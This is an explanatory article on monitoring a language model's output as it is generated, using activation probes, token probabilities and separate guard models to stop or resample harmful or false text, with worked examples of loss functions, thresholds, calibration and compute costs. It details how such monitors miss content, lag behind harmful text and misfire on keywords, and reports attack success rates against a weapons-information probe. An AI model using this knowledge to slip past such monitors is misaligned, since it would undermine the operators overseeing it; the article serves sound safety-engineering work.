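# Stopping or resampling a language model's output mid-generation on internal signals: methods, errors and costs

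## How a response can be stopped while it is being written

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer one small piece at a time. Other software can follow the answer as it grows and cut it off partway, or make the model go back and rewrite part of it. The software can decide when to do this by checking the text so far, or by checking *internal signals*, the numbers the model computes while it writes. These signals can show that an answer is false or turning harmful, sometimes before the text does. A *monitor* scores them and raises an alarm when the score gets too high. The service running the model then chooses whether to end the answer, withhold it, or discard it and have the model produce another.

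### Tokens, activations and the cache

The small pieces are *tokens*: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In its guide for developers, OpenAI shows a joke arriving as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", then "trust", then "atoms". To produce each token, the model takes in everything up to that point, including the user's prompt, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, a second attempt at the same prompt can come out differently. (Some services always take the most probable token, and then a plain second attempt just reproduces the first.)

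Between the text going in and the probabilities coming out lie the model's layers, 32 of them in a typical model with eight billion parameters. At each layer, every token has its own list of several thousand numbers, which the next layer transforms into a new list. These numbers are the *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the activations at one token and returns a score for some property, such as "part of an invented fact". In its simplest form the probe computes

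s = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights and the constant come from training on labelled examples. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which looks for harmful content during streaming, has this form, and can also take the activations of several layers joined end to end.

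The model has to compute h anyway to write the next token, so a probe adds only one short sum per token and needs no second run of the model, or *forward pass*. A separate guard model has to process the text itself. *AERIC* (2026) calls monitors "same-pass" if they use only what ordinary generation has already computed. On 63 harmful prompts to Qwen3-8B, an open model, its same-pass monitor raised the average response time by 2.34%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a guard model designed to check text as it streams, raised it by 79.40%. Some probes, however, come with small trained additions to the model's own layers. These probes need a second pass through the altered layers if the additions are not to affect the text, as De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*.

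Returning to an earlier point in a response takes little computation because the software can reuse its stored results for the tokens before that point. To predict the 1,000th token, a model needs information about the 999 before it, and to predict the 1,001st, it needs the same information plus that for one more token. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, explains how to avoid repeating this work. In these models a token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones, so later text doesn't change its representation. The software can therefore store the results for each token at each layer (the "keys" and "values") in a *key-value cache* and reuse them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, divides generation into two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt to fill the cache, then generates one token at a time,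 adding one entry per layer each time.

Returning to token 19 of an answer, called *rollback*, means deleting the cache entries after token 19 and continuing from there. The prompt and the first 19 tokens don't have to be processed again, so the only extra computation is one forward pass for each token the model rewrites. In *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) go back one token when the activations suggest a reasoning error, adjust the activations and decode that token again. Each rollback takes one forward pass, about a hundredth of a second for an eight-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. When the monitor detects no error, it adds less than 0.1% overhead.

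### Streaming and holding back

A rollback can repair the text on the server, but users may already have read the part it removes. The risk depends on when the service sends the text. By default, OpenAI's interface generates the entire output before sending any of it. Developers can instead request *streaming*, which sends each piece as the model writes it, so users can start reading sooner. OpenAI warns that streamed output is harder to moderate, because partial answers can be harder to judge. The moderation scores it offers with an answer arrive only after the full output has been generated, which is too late to interrupt a stream.

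There are compromises between sending all text immediately and holding back the whole response. Amazon's Bedrock service runs filters, which it calls guardrails, over the output of the models it hosts, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings. By default, the service holds each chunk of text until the filter has checked it, which adds some delay. The other setting sends chunks immediately and checks them in the background, so a user may see inappropriate text before the filter blocks later chunks. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* makes the same distinction for its own guardrails software and recommends streaming only for low-risk applications where speed matters.

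The chunk can be as small as one token. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks every token before release. If such a monitor flagged token 101 of a response, the user would not see that token or anything after it, but would already have received the first 100 tokens, which looked harmless when they were checked.

### One answer, from score to action

Suppose a model asked about the Forth Bridge in Scotland begins: "The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. It opened in 1896." The bridge actually opened in 1890. If each word and each full stop counts as one token, and the year as two, "18" and "96", the first sentence ends at token 11 and the second at token 19. Everything is true through token 23, the "18". The error begins at token 24, which is called the *onset*. In *Real-Time Detection of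 Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. They give a similar example, a false "born in 2002" in which the only wrong token may be the final "02".

A probe scores each token as the answer grows. Suppose the scores stay near 0.05 through the first two sentences, rise to 0.2 at "18" and jump to 0.85 at "96". If the operator sets the alarm threshold at 0.7, the monitor fires at "96", which is token 24. The *detection delay*, the number of tokens between the onset and the alarm, is zero. The activations for "96" exist only once the model has processed that token as input to choose the next one. To keep "96" off the screen, a service must therefore release its text one token behind the model.

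The service can now *abstain* or *resample*. Obeso and colleagues abstained in one experiment by halting generation as soon as any token passed the threshold and replacing the answer with a statement such as "I don't know". Here, that would discard two good sentences along with the bad one. To resample, the service could discard the whole answer and sample a new one from the prompt, or roll back to token 19 and have the model rewrite only the third sentence. Rolling back takes less compute, since a new six-token sentence takes six forward passes, whereas a new answer up to the same point takes about 25.

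The same monitor checks the new sentence, which may give the year as 1890 or leave it out. If the model puts most of its probability on wrong years, the sentence may instead contain 1894, which the probe may or may not catch. If the service was streaming without a delay, the user has already read "1896" and will see it corrected.

### Three reasons to stop

In the bridge example, the output was already wrong when the alarm came. A monitor can also be designed to raise the alarm earlier, when the output is only heading towards a problem. *AERIC* does this for dialogue in which a reply stays polite, and reasonable sentence by sentence, while drifting towards harmful content such as unsafe medical guidance. One part of its monitor is trained to predict whether harmful text will begin within a set number of tokens, rather than whether the text so far looks harmful.

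Some failures can be predicted before they begin, at least in some models. De Negri and colleagues studied responses that fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. With the open models Apertus and Llama, the median first alarm from their probes came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. With Mistral, another open model, it came after the loop had started, although the probes still caught 99% of the loops. An early alarm leaves time to prevent the failure, but when a live service stops a response, nobody finds out whether it would have gone wrong.

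The remaining reason to stop a response is that the answer is settled and more text adds nothing. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often continue well past this point. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five such models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. The answer can often be read from the model's activations early on. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict it partway through the working and stopped the model once a probe's confidence was high. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and 30% on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

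A poor test of whether the answer has settled can greatly reduce accuracy, though. Min and colleagues tried an existing rule that stops once consecutive trial answers agree. On one seven-billion-parameter model, it cut tokens by 82%, but average accuracy fell from 58.0% to 35.1%. Their own method also waits until the reasoning steps start repeating one another. On the same model, it cut tokens by 36%, and accuracy was 60.2%. This kind of stopping is meant to save computation. From here on, the main subject is outputs that are bad or becoming bad.

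### Counting right and wrong alarms

A monitor's decision about a response can turn out in four ways, whose names come from medical testing. *Positive* means a bad output, whether harmful, sensitive or wrong, so a "true positive" is a bad output that the monitor caught. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 responses. A response is flagged if any of its tokens crosses the threshold.

| | Bad outputs (positive) | Good outputs (negative) | Total |
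|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 caught (true positives) | 49 false alarms (false positives) | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 missed (false negatives) | 931 passed (true negatives) | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of bad outputs that raise an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that raise one, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are bad before any monitoring, here 2%.

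Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, point to a bad output, because few responses are bad. If the share of bad responses fell to 0.2% and the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, 10,000 responses would produce 16 correct alarms and 499 false ones, so about 3% of alarms would be right. Accuracy is misleading here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify about 980 of 1,000 responses correctly, compared with about 947 for the monitor in the table. De Negri and colleagues make the same point about repetition loops, which affected only a few percent of their responses.

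Alarms are more likely to be correct when most outputs are bad. Gupta and Kumar tested their detector on 200 competition mathematics problems, using a model that gets most of them wrong. Their published rates are consistent with 40 alarms on 150 wrong answers and 11 alarms on 50 right ones. The detection rate is only 27% and the false-alarm rate is high, at 22%, but 40 of the 51 alarms, or 78%, are correct.

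Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also disturbs more good ones. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC does not reflect when an alarm comes. De Negri and colleagues included a deliberately useless rule that flags only the last token of any response that reaches the length limit. Its AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 on all three models, but it could never stop a loop because the model had already used all its allowed tokens by the time the alarm came.

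A probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors at any threshold an operator might choose. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best probe of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long factual answers. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the true names, dates and other details, it caught 72% of the invented ones. These rates are per detail, and a long answer contains many details. If an entirely correct answer contained twenty, and false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%.

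## Training a detector that reads the model as it writes

A monitor's error rate at a given threshold depends on the signal it reads and on its training. Most monitors read next-token probabilities, the agreement among several sampled answers, or activations. These signals differ considerably in what they require and how much compute they take.

### What a monitor can read

Next-token probabilities are the cheapest signal, because the model has to compute them anyway in order to write. A monitor can look at the probability of the token just drawn, or compute the *entropy* of the whole list. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

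H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability of that token. Suppose a model is stating the year the Forth Bridge opened and has written "18". If "90" has a probability of 97% and three other endings have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If the four endings have 25% each, it is 1.39. Computing entropy requires no labelled examples or training. But entropy is also high wherever several wordings would do equally well, such as at the start of a sentence, and it is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong date. It also has little to do with harm, since every word of a dangerous recipe can be highly predictable.

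A trained classifier can extract more information from the same token probabilities. FriendliAI's *ProbGuard 0.6b* uses the most likely tokens early in a response, and their probabilities, to estimate the risk that the continuation will be unsafe. It doesn't need activations, which helps developers who use a model through a service that returns only token probabilities. FriendliAI warns that the results depend on the model, its tokenizer, the sampling settings and the length of the opening, and recommends also checking finished responses in high-risk uses.

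*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. The method samples several answers to the same prompt, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. If ten answers about the bridge give 1890 seven times, 1896 twice and 1882 once, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten give 1890, it is zero. This needs no labels, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one and some way to judge which answers agree. Doing this at every token would take far too much computation, so the method suits checking a finished answer or a single claim better than live monitoring. It also misses an error that the model repeats in all ten answers.

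A probe needs access to the activations and a set of labelled examples, but costs very little to run once trained. Its formula, written in two steps for the token at position t, is

z_t = w · h_t + b

s_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here z_t, called the *logit*, is the sum of the activations h_t, each multiplied by its weight in w, plus the constant b. It can be any number. The function σ turns a logit of −4 into a score of 0.02, a logit of 0 into 0.5 and a logit of 3 into 0.95. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

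The system in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) uses the same activations to monitor the intent of the user's request, the safety of the response and the risk of invented facts. There is some evidence that probes detect meaning as well as wording. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary text and tested it on requests written in five ciphers. The probe's AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.64 when the language model could not read the ciphers, and between 0.97 and 0.99 after they taught the model the ciphers without retraining the probe.

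### One label for the whole response

Getting the labels is harder than computing the score. A person or another model can fairly easily mark a whole response as harmful, but a live monitor needs a score at every token, and most tokens in a harmful response may be harmless.

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that grows as the scores get further from the labels. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, is −ln s for an example labelled harmful and −ln(1 − s) for one labelled harmless, where s is the score. The simplest way to train a token-level probe is to give every token the label of its response and average the loss over all tokens.

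This goes wrong when, for example, two responses to the same prompt open with the same paragraph on why some household chemicals react with each other. Response A then explains how to produce a toxic gas, and response B explains how to store the chemicals safely. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical throughout the shared opening, and the probe must give each of its tokens the same score, s, in both responses. The loss at each of these tokens is −ln s in response A and −ln(1 − s) in response B, and the sum of the two is smallest when s is 0.5.

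A score of 0.5 is reasonable as a forecast, since one of the two responses turns out harmful, but it is wrong as a judgement of the text so far. A threshold below 0.5 would stop response B in its opening paragraph, and a threshold above 0.5 would still leave the operator with a probe that training had pushed towards the middle of the scale on ordinary text.

### Averaging and weighting

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses two changes to deal with this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. During training, the probe's logit at each position is replaced with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

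z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

A token whose logit is 8 higher than its neighbours' then raises the average by only 0.5. The other change is to weight the loss. The loss at position t counts in proportion to

a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions k in the response. This function, called a *softmax*, gives the highest-scoring positions most of the weight. The constant τ controls how strongly. Near zero, almost all the weight goes to the single highest position, and when τ is very large, all positions count equally. Anthropic set it to 1.

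Shortened versions of the two responses, with invented numbers, illustrate the effect. Each has four positions, three in the shared opening and one after it. The averaged score for the ending is 0.95 in response A and 0.02 in response B. The table gives the combined loss of the two responses for two possible scores on the opening.

| Score on the shared opening | Ordinary loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
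|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 3.04 | 0.08 |

With the ordinary loss function, correctly scoring the opening as harmless produces almost three times as much loss as scoring it 0.5, but with the weighted one it produces about a tenth as much. The three low-scoring positions in response A carry less than 0.3% of its weight, so they add little to the loss even though they disagree with its label. The detector also can't get a low loss by scoring all of response A as harmless, because all four positions would then have equal weight and the loss for that response alone would be about 4.

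The weighting is much harsher on harmless responses. If a harmless response has 99 positions with a logit of −4 and one with a logit of 4, the ordinary loss is only about 0.06 because it averages the one large error with 99 small ones. The weighted loss is 3.9. Anthropic wanted this severity because a single alarm in a live service blocks everything that follows.

In use, an *exponential moving average* replaces the 16-token window:

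m_t = γ z_t + (1 − γ) m_(t−1)

Each new average mixes a fraction γ of the latest logit with the previous average, so the software stores one number per response instead of the last 16 logits. However, the average lags behind the logit. With γ at 0.1, the value He and colleagues used for their own probes, a logit that jumps from −4 to 4 and stays there takes seven tokens to pull the average above zero. That delay is acceptable for harmful instructions, which usually run to many sentences. The method would be useless for the false "1896" in the bridge example, because that error is one token long and would move the average only from −4 to −3.2.

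Anthropic tested these choices on a probe that read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The test set was about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe let through the most attacks when trained without averaging or weighting, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. Two other losses, based on the highest score reached so far in a response, did worse than the combination. A window of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. When the probe read every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and every smaller selection of layers did worse.

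The probe beat the smallest separate classifier Anthropic tried and nearly matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But an attack counted as blocked if the alarm came at any point in the response, so these results don't show how much harmful text appeared before the alarm. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

### Requiring more than one suspicious word

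Those false alarms on science may occur because softmax weighting concentrates on the few highest-scoring positions, which in a harmless conversation about biology are often the names of diseases. He and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks for fictional illnesses and suggests "Neo-Ebola". A probe trained with Anthropic's method classified the request as harmful.

Their alternative keeps the 16-token averages but computes the loss by comparing the mean of the eight highest averages in a response with the response's label. This trains the detector to score several windows high in a harmful response, and to keep the mean of even the eight highest windows low in a harmless one. For harmless responses only, the loss also includes a small penalty on the variance of the window scores, weighted toward the higher scores, to discourage isolated spikes. Applying the penalty to harmful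 responses as well made detection slightly worse, presumably because harmful content can come in separate bursts.

He and colleagues report a detection rate 35.55% higher than that of strong streaming probes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is probably a gain in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report alongside it is the difference between scores of 65.35 and 82.15 on a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. Both scores are for biology conversations with Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. Most of the improvement came from using the top eight windows, which raised the score to 78.83, and the variance penalty added the rest.

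The gain on the same measure was much smaller elsewhere, at two to three points on chemical weapons and one point or less on a general collection of high-stakes conversations. The general conversations averaged around 300 tokens, compared with around 3,000 for the weapons ones, so evidence had less room to build up. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token can sit inside all eight windows, and the method does not strictly require eight separate pieces of evidence. Eight windows gave better results than four or sixteen.

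The researchers also wrote a deliberately difficult test of 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, that contained words like the names of toxins. Every detector did worse on it, including a full language model fine-tuned as a classifier, so small probes aren't the only detectors misled by keywords. One persistent false positive was a player's request for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease.

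### Labelling individual tokens

A more direct remedy is to label the tokens themselves. *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that this is very expensive, and subjective because whether a token is harmful can depend on text far away from it. For example, it found that Qwen3Guard-8B, a commercial-grade guard model trained on token labels, made biased judgements based on isolated keywords. False facts are easier to label because a checker can mark the exact name or date that is wrong.

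A monitor can also be trained on labels for both whole responses and individual tokens, as Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) did in *From Judgment to Interference*. Theirs was about as accurate as moderation of complete responses, but read only the first 18% of the tokens on average.

A second model can supply the token labels. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) used an existing guard model to look for the point where each unsafe training response became unsafe, and it found that point in 88% of them. They then sampled 128 positions per response and labelled those before that point safe and those after it unsafe. Their detector, ToRA, adapts the upper half of the language model's layers with small trained additions, and runs the altered layers alongside the originals so that the text doesn't change. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe responses, it caught 19.9%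 of unsafe responses during streaming when trained with labels only at the end of each response, and 83.5% when trained with the 128 extra labels. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed, so testing only on finished text would not have revealed the first version's weakness during streaming.

The onsets seem mainly to speed up detection. In a single trial without them, ToRA caught 85.0% of unsafe responses, but the median alarm came 25 tokens after the onset, compared with five tokens when they were included.

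### Layers, intervals and examples

A developer also has to decide which activations to read. At each layer of the model, an *attention* step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* step then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to a running total called the *residual stream*, which most probes read. He et al. got better results by reading a step's output before it was added to the stream. For chemical weapons, feed-forward outputs beat the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points on their low-false-alarm measure, depending on the model. For biology, the best alternative beat the residual stream by 1.5 to 3.6 points. That alternative was attention output for two models and feed-forward output for the third.

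How many layers a detector should read depends on its purpose. Anthropic found that reading more layers worked better against determined attackers. Jiao and colleagues (2026) also combine many layers. Their detector, SIREN, learns how much weight to give each layer and has 250 times fewer trainable parameters than the guard models it outperformed. Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, found that a probe on one middle layer reproduced most of a strong guard model's decisions, and they present it as a lightweight substitute that favors speed over accuracy. The best single layer to read has to be found by experiment. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in a Llama model by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

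Saving activations from every layer for training takes a lot of storage. A model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each produces about 188,000 numbers per token. At two bytes each, a 1,000-token response takes up roughly 377 megabytes. Anthropic found it faster to recompute activations during training than to save and reload them, and could train several probes on them at once. Saved activations may also encode private details from the prompts, so *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) recommends limiting who can see them and how long they are kept.

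Checking every token makes sense for a probe because each check takes almost no compute. Slower monitors can check less often. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a separate guard model that checks the response after each sentence, while a buffer holds back the text and the main model keeps writing. On unsafe responses from five benchmarks, this saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens compared with checking only at the end.

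A few thousand synthetic examples can be enough to train a useful probe. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences for someone, such as a request for medical advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 high- and low-stakes examples, and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. The resulting probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health. Language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters performed similarly on the same task but used about a million times as much computation.

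McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 examples from the setting where the probe will be used raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, it rose above 0.97, better than a 70-billion-parameter model that they had only prompted. But Anthropic used about a quarter of its training set for the Claude probe and saw no improvement from adding more.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the probes would work in a live service. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones, which a live service cannot do. Even with these advantages, the best probe trained only on synthetic data caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the best language model caught 55%. A single word could also easily cause the probe to misclassify a conversation. It classified a question about carrying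 a food delivery through the "emergency exit" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency".

For that reason, McKenzie and colleagues recommend this kind of probe as a first filter in a *cascade*, where a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes some cases to one that uses more. Sending the 40% of conversations about which the probe was least certain to a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model worked as well as having that model check all of them. Earlier work by Anthropic similarly found that a probe with a moving average was the best first stage if the overhead had to stay below 5% of the compute used by the largest classifier.

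### What a probe costs per token

The computation is easy to estimate. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. For 46 layers of 4,096 activations, *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the total as

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter per token, so a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. That is roughly 21,000 times as many as the detector that reads the model's internal signals.

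The difference in waiting time is smaller, though still large. Shu and colleagues report that their single-layer probe takes less than a millisecond per token. *PlugGuard*, a larger detector with 20 million parameters, adds less than half a millisecond. The monitor in *ADTGuard*, which selects and combines several layers, is slower. It added 2.33 milliseconds per token on an eight-billion-parameter model, so a response of 1,024 tokens took 21.71 seconds instead of 19.32.

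Zibakhsh and colleagues ran three detectors on the same graphics card, each monitoring a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The detectors were SingProbe, a probe that reads three layers; their own ToRA; and a separate guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, also with 0.6 billion parameters. The percentages for added time are for a conversation of about 2,000 tokens.

| | SingProbe | ToRA | Separate guard |
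|---|---|---|---|
| Added time per token | 0.05 ms (1.6%) | 0.11 ms (3.5%) | 2.3–3.5 ms (85.9%) |
| Unsafe responses caught, threshold set for 5% false alarms | 71.8% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Unsafe responses caught, threshold set for 1% false alarms | 48.5% | 59.5% | 61.0% |
| Median detection delay at the 5% setting | 7 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |

The guard took roughly 50 times as long as the probe, far less than 21,000 times. When a graphics card generates a single response, it spends most of each step fetching the model's weights from memory rather than doing arithmetic. A guard adds a full set of weights to fetch, while a probe adds very few. Over 500 tokens, the probe would add about 24 milliseconds and the guard well over a second.

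That comparison puts separate guards at a disadvantage, since it pairs a small model with a guard of equal size and handles one conversation at a time. A busy service can share one guard among many conversations. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) measured 22.2 milliseconds for a guard to check one token of one response, but only 23.7 milliseconds to check a token from each of 64 responses, or 0.37 milliseconds per token. The guard also checks one token while the main model writes the next, so users wait longer only if the guard is slower than the main model. The guard still uses hardware that a probe does not need.

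SingProbe's lower detection rates are also partly due to how the thresholds were set. Zibakhsh and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of one collection of safe responses. On another collection of safe responses, SingProbe flagged 4.8%, ToRA 8.3% and the guard 8.6%. ToRA and the guard therefore caught more unsafe responses while also stopping more safe ones than intended.

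## Deciding when to raise the alarm

An operator usually chooses a threshold by deciding what share of good answers the monitor may wrongly interrupt. A 1% limit on false alarms is much looser per token than per response, because a monitor that checks every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm on the same answer.

### Many chances to misfire

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the tokens in good text, and one flagged token is enough to stop a response. If errors on different tokens were independent, the chance of stopping a good response of n tokens would be

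1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If a monitor wrongly flags one token in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will stop 11% of good 120-token responses and 63% of good 1,000-token responses. To stop only 1% of good 1,000-token responses, it could wrongly flag only one token in 100,000.

In practice the errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context. Their scores rise and fall together, so false alarms come in runs. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of neighbouring tokens in correct text, and the correlation took roughly 22 tokens to fade. If false alarms come in runs of 20, good 1,000-token responses still average one wrongly flagged token each, but those tokens are concentrated in about one response in 20. The monitor therefore stops about 5% of good responses, rather than the 63%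 it would stop if errors were independent.

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the false-alarm rate per response can lie anywhere between the per-token rate and n times that rate, where n is the number of tokens in the response. For 1,000 tokens at 0.1% each, the range is 0.1% to 100%. Measuring the per-token rate, even on a very large number of tokens, is therefore not enough to work out how many answers a monitor will wrongly interrupt.

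False alarms also accumulate when a service attempts a task several times. A monitor that wrongly stops 5% of attempts would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of tasks with ten independent attempts. If users or reviewers deal with alarms once per task, the operator should measure the share of tasks with at least one false alarm.

### Setting the threshold on whole responses

A response triggers an alarm if its highest token score is above the threshold. To set the threshold, the operator can run the monitor over good responses that were not used in training and record the highest score in each. With 1,000 good responses and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest of these scores, so that ten responses exceed it. This method requires no assumptions about response length or the correlation between token scores, because each recorded score is the maximum over a whole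 response. If the monitor uses a moving average, the operator records the highest value of that average instead.

However, ten alarms in this sample don't guarantee a rate of 1% on the next responses. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe two corrections. The weaker one keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, over all the samples the operator might have drawn. If k of n good responses exceed the threshold, it requires

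(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

which allows nine alarms in 1,000 instead of ten. The stronger correction keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small share of possible samples, such as 5%. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, calculate it from the binomial distribution. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain four or fewer alarms only 2.9% of the time, but five or fewer 6.6% of the time. So the operator can allow only four.

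| Claim about the false-alarm rate | Alarms allowed in 1,000 good responses |
|---|---|
| It was 1% in this sample | 10 |
| It is at most 1%, averaged over possible samples | 9 |
| It is at most 1%, with 95% confidence | 4 |

The stricter claim requires a higher threshold, which catches fewer bad outputs. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the stricter claim when a single violation would do serious harm and there are enough labelled responses.

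A 1% overall rate can also include very different rates for different kinds of responses. If half of the good responses have 120 tokens, half have 1,000, and errors are independent, a threshold that stops 1% overall stops about 0.2% of the short ones and 1.8% of the long ones. The rate can also vary by subject. In one of Gao's tests, on AI agents handling simulated office tasks, a text-based monitor wrongly flagged 2.7% of good cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack, a messaging program. An operator can set separate thresholds for different lengths or topics, but each threshold needs its own calibration responses.

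An operator who cares most about misses can also use this procedure to limit them, by taking the highest score in each of a set of bad responses and choosing a threshold that nearly all of those scores exceed. Schirmer and colleagues kept the miss rate within its limit this way, but setting a low limit led to many false alarms. For serious harms, it is hard to find enough real examples to calibrate on.

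### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

A limit of 1% is only a guess at what the service can afford. If the operator can put a cost on each kind of error, the threshold follows from the costs. Let F be the cost of stopping a good output, M the cost of letting a bad one through, and p the probability that this output is bad. Stopping it costs (1 − p)F on average, because stopping does damage only if the output was good. Letting it through costs pM. Stopping is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

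p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the service should stop an output that is more likely bad than good. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it should stop any output with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being bad. This policy can be right even if most of the outputs it stops are good.

For example, a service might produce 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are bad. Its monitor catches 70% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

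| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad responses | 700 caught | 300 missed |
| 999,000 good responses | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 passed |

The monitor prevents 700 misses and causes 9,990 false alarms. Leaving aside its running costs, it is worth using only if 700M is greater than 9,990F, so a miss must be more than about 14.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The probability rule gives the same threshold when applied to all the alarms together, because 700 of the 10,690 alarms (6.5%) are correct, and F/(F + M) is also 6.5% when M is 14.3 times F.

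A monitor can pass this test overall and still have too low a threshold. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, raising the detection rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 3%. The monitor now catches 100 more bad responses and stops 19,980 more good ones. Each extra catch adds about 200 false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 200 times as harmful as a false alarm. The operator should lower the threshold further only if the additional catches justify the additional false alarms, regardless of the average over all alarms.

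A false alarm that makes the user wait two seconds for a second draft does far less harm than one that ends the conversation, so the same probe may need different thresholds for different actions. If a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule would stop even an average response from this service, and the service shouldn't answer such prompts at all without some way to tell which answers are safe.

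A probe's score is usually not the probability that the rule requires. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of good and bad examples, so a score of 0.5 means that the activations are equally typical of both. In the service above, 999 of every 1,000 outputs are good, so an output with that score is still almost certainly good. If the score was an accurate probability on the balanced training data, the correction is

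p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

At a base rate of 0.1%, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of 1.9%. When M is 20 times F, stopping makes sense once the probability reaches 4.8%, which requires a score of 0.98.

Even this correction assumes accurate scores. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calls it "naive" to set a threshold equal to the permitted risk, because that assumes exact calibration and leaves no margin for a small sample. Repeated checking makes the problem worse. A score that is correct on average over all tokens may still be too high when it first crosses a threshold, because an upward error is most likely then. Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated their monitors' scores to match observed success rates, but the false-alarm rates over whole runs still exceeded the intended limits. A safer method is to try several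 thresholds on held-out whole responses, count the catches and false alarms at each, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost at the expected base rate.

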